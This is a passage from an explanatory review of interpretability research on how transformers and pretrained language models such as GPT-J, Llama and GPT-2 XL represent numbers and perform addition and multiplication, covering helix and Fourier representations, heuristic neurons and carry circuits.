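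Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by this factor. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They could not have told the methods apart from the embeddings, because both networks had circles.

The researchers also varied the attention gradually between fixed and normal. Networks with more normal attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Some appeared to mix the two methods. But most networks that solved the task failed the team's strict test for circular embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not explain how they add.

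*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm covers the Clock, the Pizza and other apparently conflicting findings. For example, earlier researchers had found that one-layer MLPs use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Whether two methods count as the same depends on how much detail the description leaves out. The Clock and the Pizza both combine evidence from several circles and favour the right answer, but they use different operations and are weak on different inputs, which matters for predicting a model's mistakes.

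Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, with no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern becomes simple when the numbers are ordered as powers of one base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way, then adds on circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating diffusion model that learned modular addition from pictures also combines periodic features through trigonometric identities.

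### Ordinary sums in a pretrained model

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and a circle of last digits can't distinguish 95 from 85. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the rest of the method in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right.

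The researchers used the logit lens to see which answers each attention block and MLP promoted, which gave a score for every number from 0 to 520. They then used a Fourier transform to split the list of scores into waves with different periods. Waves with long periods favoured numbers of about the right size, while those with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 favoured numbers with the right remainder. For 15+93, which is 108, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers.

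The team then filtered components out of the model's attention and MLP outputs. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Removed components | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors match the roles of the components. Without the long-period components in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short-period components in attention, they were off by less than 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59 also separates the last digit from the rough size, although Ameisen and colleagues used a different method and model.

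Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly does the modular addition. Their results support the claim about MLPs better than the one about attention. Accuracy was 78.4% after filtering short periods from attention alone but 27.1% after filtering them from the MLPs too, so the MLPs must also supply much of the information about remainders. The filters also show only which part of the model passes on the information, so a late attention head could be copying a last digit that an earlier MLP worked out.

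The periodic structure came from pretraining on text. GPT-2 XL trained on the same sums from a random start reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no short-period components and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from a random start, but it reached 100% in all five runs when only its number embeddings came from the pretrained model and were frozen, with everything else trained from scratch.

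The team suspects that larger commercial models use the same mechanism, because every error GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on these sums was a multiple of 10, as were 87% of the errors made by Google's PaLM 2. This is weak evidence, since a model that added column by column and dropped a carry would make the same mistakes.

### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a formula for the whole representation. They studied three pretrained models without further training, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of these right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The formula for the residual stream at the token for a is

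helix(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list B(a) contains the number itself and its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix C is the direction in the residual stream that represents one entry of the list. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

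If the model adds by rotation, 36+59 works like this:

| Part | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

The line would be enough with perfect precision, but not with noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and the fit looked nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers using positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The circle with period 100 has a similar problem, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, so that circle can correct small errors in the size estimate.

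The choice of periods is partly a matter of judgement. GPT-J's vectors have clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but the peak at 2 disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. The researchers included a period of 100 because that component was large and because people count in tens. They also found that the vectors change abruptly at the number 100, so they don't claim that the same helix continues into three-digit numbers.

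### How much of the number does the helix capture?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by patching. For 12+59, for example, they replaced GPT-J's vector for 12 with the helix formula's version of 36 and measured how much the logit for 95 rose. The target was the rise produced by patching in the model's real vector for 36. They also tried a polynomial and principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and assumes nothing about their shape. All three methods used nine dimensions.

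The table shows each method's effect as a share of the real vector's effect, using the best layer for each:

| Task | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% | 44% |

The helix recovers most of the effect in addition and subtraction, and beats PCA on both. The figures above 100% for remainders are probably noise, since even the real vector changed the logit by only about 1 on that task. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to numbers in a random order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors altogether.

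On three of the tasks, the helix does worse than PCA, and on division by 5 it does no better than the polynomial. Solving x − a = 0 requires only copying a, yet the helix gives just 68% of the effect, so GPT-J's vector for 36 contains information that identifies the number but isn't in the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may use additional structure.

### From two helices to one

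GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two operands' helices to the last token. Mamidanna and colleagues found roughly the same transfer layers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

They also found five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, that read the finished answer from the last token and write it to the output. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, its attention could contribute strongly to the last digit without calculating it.

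The helix for a + b is the main evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock method. At some layers, its nine parameters describe the last token's vector better than 27 dimensions of PCA. The researchers also modelled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons as combinations of waves in a, b and a + b. When all other neurons were held at their averages, the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

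But a helix for the answer doesn't show how the model found the answer. If a model represents 95 the same way as an answer and as an operand, its vector for 95 will be on the helix whatever method it used. A lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 could write the point at 180° on the circle with period 10 without rotating anything, and the Pizza method would also end up at that point. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how the MLPs combine the two operands' helices into one, which is the important step. They suggest that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but say they couldn't isolate that calculation in the model.

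Under the Pizza method, but not the Clock, the signal for the right last digit on the circle with period 10 should weaken as the operands' last digits get closer to five apart, as it does for 0 and 5. This could be checked on GPT-J.

The evidence is also weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition. The helix describes its operands well, but the helix for a + b explains less of what happens at the last token than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. Their detailed account is of GPT-J, which gets a fifth of the sums wrong.

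GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it representing a number's size and last digit separately. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46% are exactly 10 too low and 28% are exactly 10 too high. A forgotten carry couldn't make an answer too high, and the researchers found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the final step, where GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and so are also high for numbers 10 away from the right answer.

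### When a period is usable

*Convergent Evolution*, by the team behind the GPT-2 XL study and one new colleague, shows that a strong peak at period 10 is not reliable evidence that a model's vectors encode the last digit. The researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every pretrained language model they examined. They found the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

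A simple example shows how a peak can be useless. Put every number on a line at position

A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

so that 37 is at 7A + 3B. If B is tiny, all numbers ending in 7 sit close together, and a linear probe can pick them out. If B is very large, the numbers are in their usual order, and the ones ending in 7 are scattered among the others. The height of the peak depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases. The team proved a general version of this. Without a peak at a given period, no linear probe can find the remainder, but a peak of any height is compatible with a probe that does barely better than chance.

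This weakens any argument based on a spectrum alone. It is less of a problem for the studies of modular addition and GPT-2 XL, which also showed that removing the periodic components made performance collapse.

To find out when the last digit becomes readable, the researchers trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing one thing at a time. The scores are for a linear probe that predicts the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

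| Model and training | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Transformer with the Muon optimiser | 85 |
| Same, with the AdamW optimiser | 72 |
| Same as first row, at most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
| Same as first row, only 1 number visible at a time | 45 |
| Same as first row, context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Same as first row, numbers swapped between documents | 29 |
| Same as first row, every number replaced at random | about 0 |
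| LSTM | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |

All the transformers had nearly the same peaks, even the one trained on random numbers. The probe scores show that a model learns about last digits from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. The architecture also matters. An LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe found nothing. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, partly fixed this. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, made a smaller difference. Muon did better for the transformer, but AdamW did slightly better for Mamba-2, another architecture.

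Models trained only on addition need a different source of structure. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into chunks of three, every chunk of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000:

chunk of answer = (chunk of a + chunk of b + carry) mod 1,000

This forces the model to do modular addition, which is probably why the team's models learned readable remainders from chunked numbers but not from single tokens. When every number and answer was a single token, no sum had to wrap around, and the embeddings varied with the random initialisation and the optimiser. This may also explain why GPT-2 XL, whose numbers were single tokens too, learned no short periods when Zhou's team trained it from scratch.

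The periods depend on the number system too. A model that learned addition in base 15 encoded remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 10, a number's parity and its remainder on division by 5 determine its last digit, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 has no such split, and the model that learned addition in base 16 showed no readable remainders.

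Large pretrained models encode more periods than the 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the helix. A probe on Llama 3 8B recovers a number's remainder on division by 3 with a score of 99.8. On DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the probe scores 84 for division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. The experiment doesn't show whether the models use these remainders for addition.

### Helix, digits or line

Other researchers have proposed a circular code for decimal digits (Levy and Geva, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024) and a line (Zhu, Dai and Sui, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, 2025). Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the causal evidence for both limited. Their experiment with GPT-J makes it unlikely that addition relies on a line alone. The digit code is harder to separate from the helix because both have a circle with period 10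 for the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark count decimal digits as a kind of generalised helix.

The two codes differ in how they treat the tens. A digit code gives 31 and 39 the same tens digit and 40 a new one. On the helix's circle with period 100, 39 and 40 are neighbours, while 31 and 39 are 29° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence that position changes gradually like this in GPT-J. They fitted a circle with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where the missing numbers fell. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95, whereas a digit code would put all the nineties in one place.

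Results from Llama 3 8B seem to fit a digit-by-digit representation better than a helix. Yan and Baeumel et al. could often change one digit of an answer without changing the others, although Yan's digit directions rotated depending on the preceding digit. These experiments changed the calculation or the answer, while the helix fits best at the operands, so both descriptions could be right about different stages. An attribution graph wouldn't settle the question, because features such as "_6" and "~30" each cover only part of either representation.

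A patching experiment could distinguish a digit code from a helix. In the sum 39+20, the experiment would keep the part of the vector for 39 that encodes its last digit and take everything else from the vector for 31. If the model uses a digit code, the tens digit is still 3, and the answer should still be 59. If it uses a helix, the patched vector encodes a size of about 31 and a last digit of 9. The closest number to 31 that ends in 9 is 29, so the answer should be 49.

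## Do models add by rules of thumb or by carrying digits?

To add 36+59 on paper, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. A helix or a digit code describes how a model might represent the two numbers, but not whether it computes the carry. Researchers have mostly found large collections of partial rules in pretrained language models, while in small transformers trained only on arithmetic they have found parts that detect carries and pass them along. These studies used different numbers and tokens, which explains much of the disagreement.

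### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the partial rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four pretrained models without further training: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Most of their experiments used problems with two operands from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations, and a single-token answer. They ignored remainders in division, so the answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11.

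They first used activation patching to find a circuit of components. For addition in Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the MLPs recovered 97% of the model's performance. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. Three heads mattered for all four operations. One copies the first operand to the "=" token, another the second operand, and the third the operator. The two operand heads are in the 17th and 16th layers, where Mamidanna and colleagues also found the operands arriving.

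Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last token, starting about halfway through the network. The team therefore looked for the rules in the MLPs of the last 16 layers. They patched each neuron in those MLPs one at a time, averaged the effects over many prompts, and kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total. The model still gave the right answers when the other neurons in those layers were held at their average values. The sets of important neurons for any two operations overlapped by 54% on average, so the team treated each operation as a separate circuit.

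To find out what a neuron does, they looked at both its input and its output. They drew its operand plot, then used the logit lens to see which numbers it promotes when active. Many plots had a pattern that a person could name, and the team sorted these patterns into five types of heuristic, or rule of thumb:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result is in a certain interval | Layer 24, neuron 12439: subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
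| Modulo | An operand or the result has a certain remainder | Layer 29, neuron 1647: subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | The digits of an operand or the result fit a template | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The operands are equal | Layer 30, neuron 8806: a number minus itself, promoting 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A neuron promoting 4, 5 and 7 |

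The paper's running example is 226 − 68 = 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as the first operand being even. No single neuron picks out 158, but their small contributions together do.

Neurons that respond to the result usually promote suitable answers directly, but those that respond to only one operand often don't. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 is active when the operands are small, but the numbers it promotes most strongly include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons indirect heuristics and think they supply information to later neurons. The first MLP also has neurons that supply facts about individual numbers, such as one for numbers ending in 8 and another for numbers above 100.

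### Do the heuristics produce the answers?

The team used a program to sort the neurons by rule. If a rule covers k of the possible problems, the program takes the k problems on which the neuron is most active and checks how many the rule covers. For rules about results, it first multiplies the neuron's activity by how much the neuron promotes the right answer. A neuron matches a rule if the rule covers at least 60% of those k problems, and it can match several rules. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

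That figure is less impressive than it looks because the 60% threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. A neuron that responded to problems at random would have an overlap of about 50% with "the first operand is even", but only about 1% with "the result ends in 64". The team chose the threshold after estimating by hand how many mistakes it would cause.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested the rules by ablation. For each rule, they set all its neurons to zero and tried 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on the others. They say it didn't fall further because many neurons miss some of the problems that their rule should cover, and because each problem depends on several rules, so the remaining rules can still produce the answer.

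In another test, they worked out which rules should apply to a given problem and removed the neurons that fit those rules best. This hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. The result held in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia 6.9B or GPT-J.

These tests show that the neurons matter, but the comparison is biased towards the hypothesis. Neurons whose rule doesn't apply to a problem are often barely active on it, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove neurons that are just as active on the problem but whose activity the classification doesn't explain.

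Nikankin's team also asked why the models make mistakes. When a model answered wrongly, relevant rules still applied to the problem, but together they contributed too little to the correct answer's logit. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong answers had more relevant neurons behind them, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower.

### From early training to the final model

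A model might switch methods during training, as the modular-addition network did when it went from memorising answers to computing them with circles. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They compared copies ranging from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

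The neurons that follow a rule in the final model took on that rule gradually, some of them early on, with no sudden change. In each earlier copy of the model, these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all its heuristic neurons. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that the model first used a separate method that later disappeared.

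However, this experiment used only problems that the model got right, and Pythia 6.9B gets few right. A model that adds well could develop differently during training. On operands up to 300, the fully trained Pythia's accuracy was 30% for addition and 4% for subtraction, compared with 97% and 96% for Llama 3 8B.

### Neither memorised nor an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise answers nor use a general algorithm. The case against memorised answers is strong. A model that had stored each of the 90,601 sums with operands from 0 to 300 would need neurons that respond to particular sums. The models have instead memorised rules, and most of the important neurons respond to a property that hundreds or thousands of sums share.

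The argument that models don't add by an algorithm depends on what counts as one. The team means something like column addition, a fixed series of steps that works for every pair of numbers. But a close enough estimate of the sum, combined with its exact last digit, also determines the answer for every pair, so a model that reliably combines the two could reasonably be said to use an algorithm. A model that makes mistakes may still be using one, because a network can carry out a correct method imprecisely.

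The word "bag" suggests that the rules have no order. The indirect heuristics supposedly feed later neurons, which would give the rules some order, but the ablations didn't trace any connections between neurons. Ameisen and colleagues did trace connections between features, and they call the result a "graph of heuristics" because it still consists of rules, but in sequence.

The list of rule types also leaves out most joint conditions on the two operands. Apart from identical operands, each type describes one operand or the result, so there was no category for lookup-table features, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", or for "the last digits add up to 10 or more". A neuron that detected a carry would have been mislabelled or left in the unexplained 9%. The study is therefore good evidence that the models rely on many partial rules, but weak evidence that they don't compute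 carries. The team acknowledges that its categories come from what people can recognise.

### A graph made of neurons

Later work made such neurons the nodes of a graph. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Many earlier comparisons measured the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. On a grammar task, circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from that output. With a better way of scoring importance, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. The same team later developed ADAG, the automatic grouping method.

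Their graph, like a transcoder graph, is linear around one prompt. They freeze the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their recorded values. A neuron's importance is then

score(s) = aₛ × ∂m/∂aₛ

where aₛ is the activation of neuron s and m is the sum of the top five logits. For an edge from s to a later neuron t, they calculate

flow(s → t) = (aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ) / aₜ × score(t)

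The edge from s to t gets t's score multiplied by the share of t's activation that comes directly from s. If s supplies 3 of t's activation of 4, and t has a score of 2, the edge gets 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. The method blocks routes through other MLPs so that only direct influence counts.

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two different readings of the residual stream, so even with the rest frozen, doubling the stream quadruples the activation. Multiplying the stream by the derivative would therefore attribute twice the actual activation to the stream. The team corrects for this by halving the derivative at each such multiplication, so that the attributions add up correctly from layer to layer.

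A graph of neurons doesn't require training an imitation of the model, so it has no error nodes to account for the imitation's mistakes. But one prompt can involve hundreds of neurons, and the team had to leave out 12 that were active on every input.

Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose importance depended on some property of the sum. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron has a higher importance score on a random sum with the property than on one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means no relationship, while values near 0 or 1 mean a strong one.

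| Property of the sum | Present in the Claude graph? | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | yes | Layer 21, neuron 10677: sums ending in 1 (AUROC 0.999) |
| Tens digit | yes | Layer 28, neuron 9549: tens digit of 1 (0.891) |
| Odd or even | new | Layer 21, neuron 9178 |
| Divisible by 5 | new | One neuron in the final layer |

For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more. The plots of these neurons show the same thin diagonals, ten apart, as the plots of the last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora's team acknowledges that Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons of this kind. The new study measured how much these neurons contribute to the answer on each sum, but it reports no interventions for addition.

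The tens-digit neurons were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suspect that some track the approximate size of the sum instead. The neurons' scores support this. Several stand out for two neighbouring tens digits. One in layer 20, for example, scores 0.93 for tens digits of both 3 and 4, as would a neuron that responds to sums between about 30 and 50. Another, in layer 19, stands out for tens digits of 2 and 7, which is what a wave with a period of 50 would produce.

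Last digits show a similar pattern. Three neurons, all in layers 19 and 20, respond strongly to two neighbouring last digits, while most of the neurons for a single digit are in later layers. The model may first place the sum on a circle and then read off the exact digit, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Arora's team also looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder when divided by each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, no neuron did much better than chance. Probes on Llama 3 8B can recover remainders for division by 3 almost perfectly, but these results suggest that the closely related model Arora's team studied doesn't use them much for addition. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to divisors like 3, 7 and 13, but they covered four operations and counted rules about operands as well as results.

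None of this would have been clear from the labels a language model wrote for the neurons. One neuron matters almost exclusively when a sum ends in 7, but its label was about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents. The label is not exactly wrong, since those years end in 7, but nobody reading it would connect the neuron with addition.

### Transformers that learn to carry

A transformer trained only on addition doesn't need to represent anything else, and its trainers choose its tokens. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer model with three attention heads to add pairs of five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model couldn't have memorised the rest.

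It wrote its answers from left to right, so it couldn't start with the units, as people do. For each digit of the answer, it had to work out in advance whether the columns to the right would produce a carry. Quirke and Barez divide the work into small subtasks for each column:

- Base add is the last digit of the column's own sum, so 7+5 gives 2.
- Make carry is whether the column's digits add up to 10 or more.
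- Make sum 9 is whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass through.

The model uses three attention heads to write the thousands digit. One does the base add for the thousands column, another checks whether the hundreds column makes a carry or sums to 9, and the third checks whether the tens column makes a carry. The MLP then combines the results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, which the researchers think the MLP stores as a table, though they haven't proved this. When they replaced the output of the base-add head with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected, because these sums don't need those heads.

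This method looks only two columns to the right. It handles 45+55, where the units make a carry, the tens sum to 9 and pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 1. But in 445+555, the same carry has to pass through two columns:

| Column | Digits | Sum before carrying | Carry from the right | Digit written | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5+5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 4+5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
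| Hundreds | 4+5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the thousands digit, the one-layer method finds that the hundreds sum to 9, so a carry from the tens would pass through. It then checks whether the tens produce a carry by themselves, without accounting for the units. Since 4+5 is 9, it finds no carry and writes 0 in the thousands place. It correctly writes 0 for the other digits, so its answer is 0 instead of 1,000. The real model did have high loss on this kind of sum.

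The explanation also predicts roughly how often the model should fail. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 make a carry and 10 sum to 9, so three given neighbouring columns have this pattern in 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45% of random sums. The pattern can occur in three places in a five-digit sum, so it appears in 1.35% of random sums. Quirke and colleagues report that a one-layer model of this kind got 12,621 sums per million wrong, or 1.26%. If their test questions were close to random, this pattern accounts for nearly all the model's mistakes.

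### The algorithm as a graph

Quirke and colleagues found that a second layer solves the problem. Their two-layer models classify each column by its sum. A column definitely makes a carry if its sum is 10 or more, might if it is 9, and can't if it is 8 or less. The models then resolve the uncertain columns from right to left, and each makes a carry if the column to its right does. For 445+555, the units make a carry, so the tens do too, and so do the hundreds. The model can therefore write the 1 in 1000 first, and it already has the carries it needs for the other digits.

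The researchers draw this as a graph in which each node is a subtask for one column and the arrows show which results it depends on. They then map the subtasks onto nodes in the transformer, where a node is an attention head or MLP at one token position. The main five-digit model uses 36 of these nodes.

The researchers specify in advance what a node that performs each subtask should look like. For example, a node that classifies the tens column should attend to both tens digits, and its outputs should fall into separate clusters, one for each of the few classes. When they replace its output with an average, the model should make mistakes only on sums where a carry from the tens matters. To check this, they sort test questions by how many columns a carry has to pass through.

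Quirke and colleagues start with an algorithm and look for nodes that fit it. This is almost the reverse of how researchers make an attribution graph, where Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edges first and then decide what the nodes mean. Quirke and colleagues had already rejected two other algorithms, so the search for matching nodes can fail. All 15 of their new two-layer addition models, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, contained the required subtasks. But these tests examine nodes one at a time, so the evidence is stronger for the nodes than for the edges between them.

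Most of the models are extremely accurate. The models for up to 13 digits got at most three sums per million wrong. The 14-digit model got 199 wrong, and the 15-digit model got 10 wrong.

Even these models use lookup tables, because finding the last digit of 7+5 means mapping one of 100 digit pairs to one of ten answers. These tables differ from the bag of heuristics in that each one handles a single column and passes a definite result to the next.

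The researchers also copied addition models into larger ones and trained those on both addition and subtraction. In one example, the new model used 42 of the 48 inserted nodes for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for those with a negative answer, so many did all three. A head that had computed 7+5 now also seemed to compute 7−5, while other heads read the operator and the sign so that the MLP could select the right result. A node can therefore perform several tasks even in a model trained only on arithmetic.

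### Carries in multiplication

In long multiplication, carries can be much larger than 1. For 36 × 59, the units column is 6 × 9 = 54, so you write 4 and carry 5. The tens column is 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 = 57, and the carry makes it 62, so you write 2 and carry 6. The hundreds column is 3 × 5 = 15, which becomes 21. The answer is 2,124. In symbols, if S is the sum of the products in a column and γ is the carry coming in, then

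digit = (S + γ) mod 10

next carry = (S + γ) / 10, rounded down

Small transformers usually fail to learn this when they have to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit of the answer depends on many digits of both operands and on every carry to its right. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* that part of the problem is how the numbers are written.

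They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers. Without spaces between digits, the best accuracy was 1%. With a space token between digits, it was 89%, and two more runs reached 80% and 78%. They ran the version without spaces only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

The spaces between digits probably help because the model can use a space's position entirely to predict the next digit. Without spaces, it must use each digit's position both to represent that digit and to predict the next one. But spaces also give the model more positions to calculate in, and Satariyan and colleagues haven't yet tested which of these effects matters.

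The model with spaces learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. The outermost columns contain one product each, while the middle column contains four and receives some of the largest carries. Most of the final model's mistakes were also in the middle digits and were almost always off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would cause.

When the researchers plotted the residual stream at the space before a middle digit, the points formed a ring, ordered by the carry coming into that column. They call this ring a carry dial. In the last layer, the points regrouped by the digit the model was about to write.

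To test whether the model uses the dial, they patched that position between multiplications with the same column sum but different carries. If the column sum is 57, for example, a carry of 10 gives the digit 7 and a carry of 5 gives 2, so replacing the first model state with the second should change the 7 to a 2. For the thousands column, the patches worked in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other position at those depths had almost no effect.

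This is more direct evidence for a carry than anything yet found in pretrained models, but Satariyan's team points out that, because the column sums match, the position might hold the total, 62, instead of the carry, 5. The two could be told apart if the second multiplication had a column sum of 54 and a carry of 5. Copying its carry would then give 57 + 5 = 62 and a digit of 2, while copying its total would give 59 and a digit of 9. The patches also only partly worked in three of the columns. In two of those, the carry seems to appear first at the neighbouring position and move to its own later.

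### Do pretrained models have a carry?

No study described so far has isolated a carry in a pretrained model in this way. In the published Haiku graph for 36+59, size estimates determine whether the answer is 85 or 95. GPT-J's mistakes don't look like dropped carries.

The experiments by Baeumel and colleagues come closer to a test. Their patches in Llama 3 8B often changed one digit of the answer and kept the others, but their sums contained no carries. Researchers could use the same method on a sum with a carry, such as 347+235=582, where 7+5 carries a 1 into the tens. They would replace the activations of the units neurons with those from 261+512, where 1+2 doesn't carry. If these neurons supply only the last digit, the answer should become 583. If they also supply the carry, it should become 573.

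Satariyan and colleagues also cite *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), by Baeumel and two co-authors, among studies whose findings don't fit a carry moving from right to left. Such findings wouldn't rule out a simpler kind of carry. The one-layer transformer also lacks a complete right-to-left procedure, yet one of its heads clearly checks for carries.

High scores for component circuits don't help determine whether models add by rules of thumb or by carrying digits. Arora and colleagues tested their scoring method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing such methods. The arithmetic circuits it found in Llama 3.1 matched the whole model almost perfectly at every circuit size. But those circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so an MLP that calculates a carry looks the same in them as one that estimates a number's size.

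### Why the studies disagree

Tokenisation is probably the main reason models can add without carrying digits. Llama 3 8B writes "500" as one token, so it can produce the whole number at once. The answers to 244+255 (499) and 245+255 (500) differ in all three digits, and column addition needs a carry through the tens to get the second one right. But a model with a size estimate of about 500 and the correct last digit only has to pick the nearest number ending in that digit, so the long carry makes the sum no harder.

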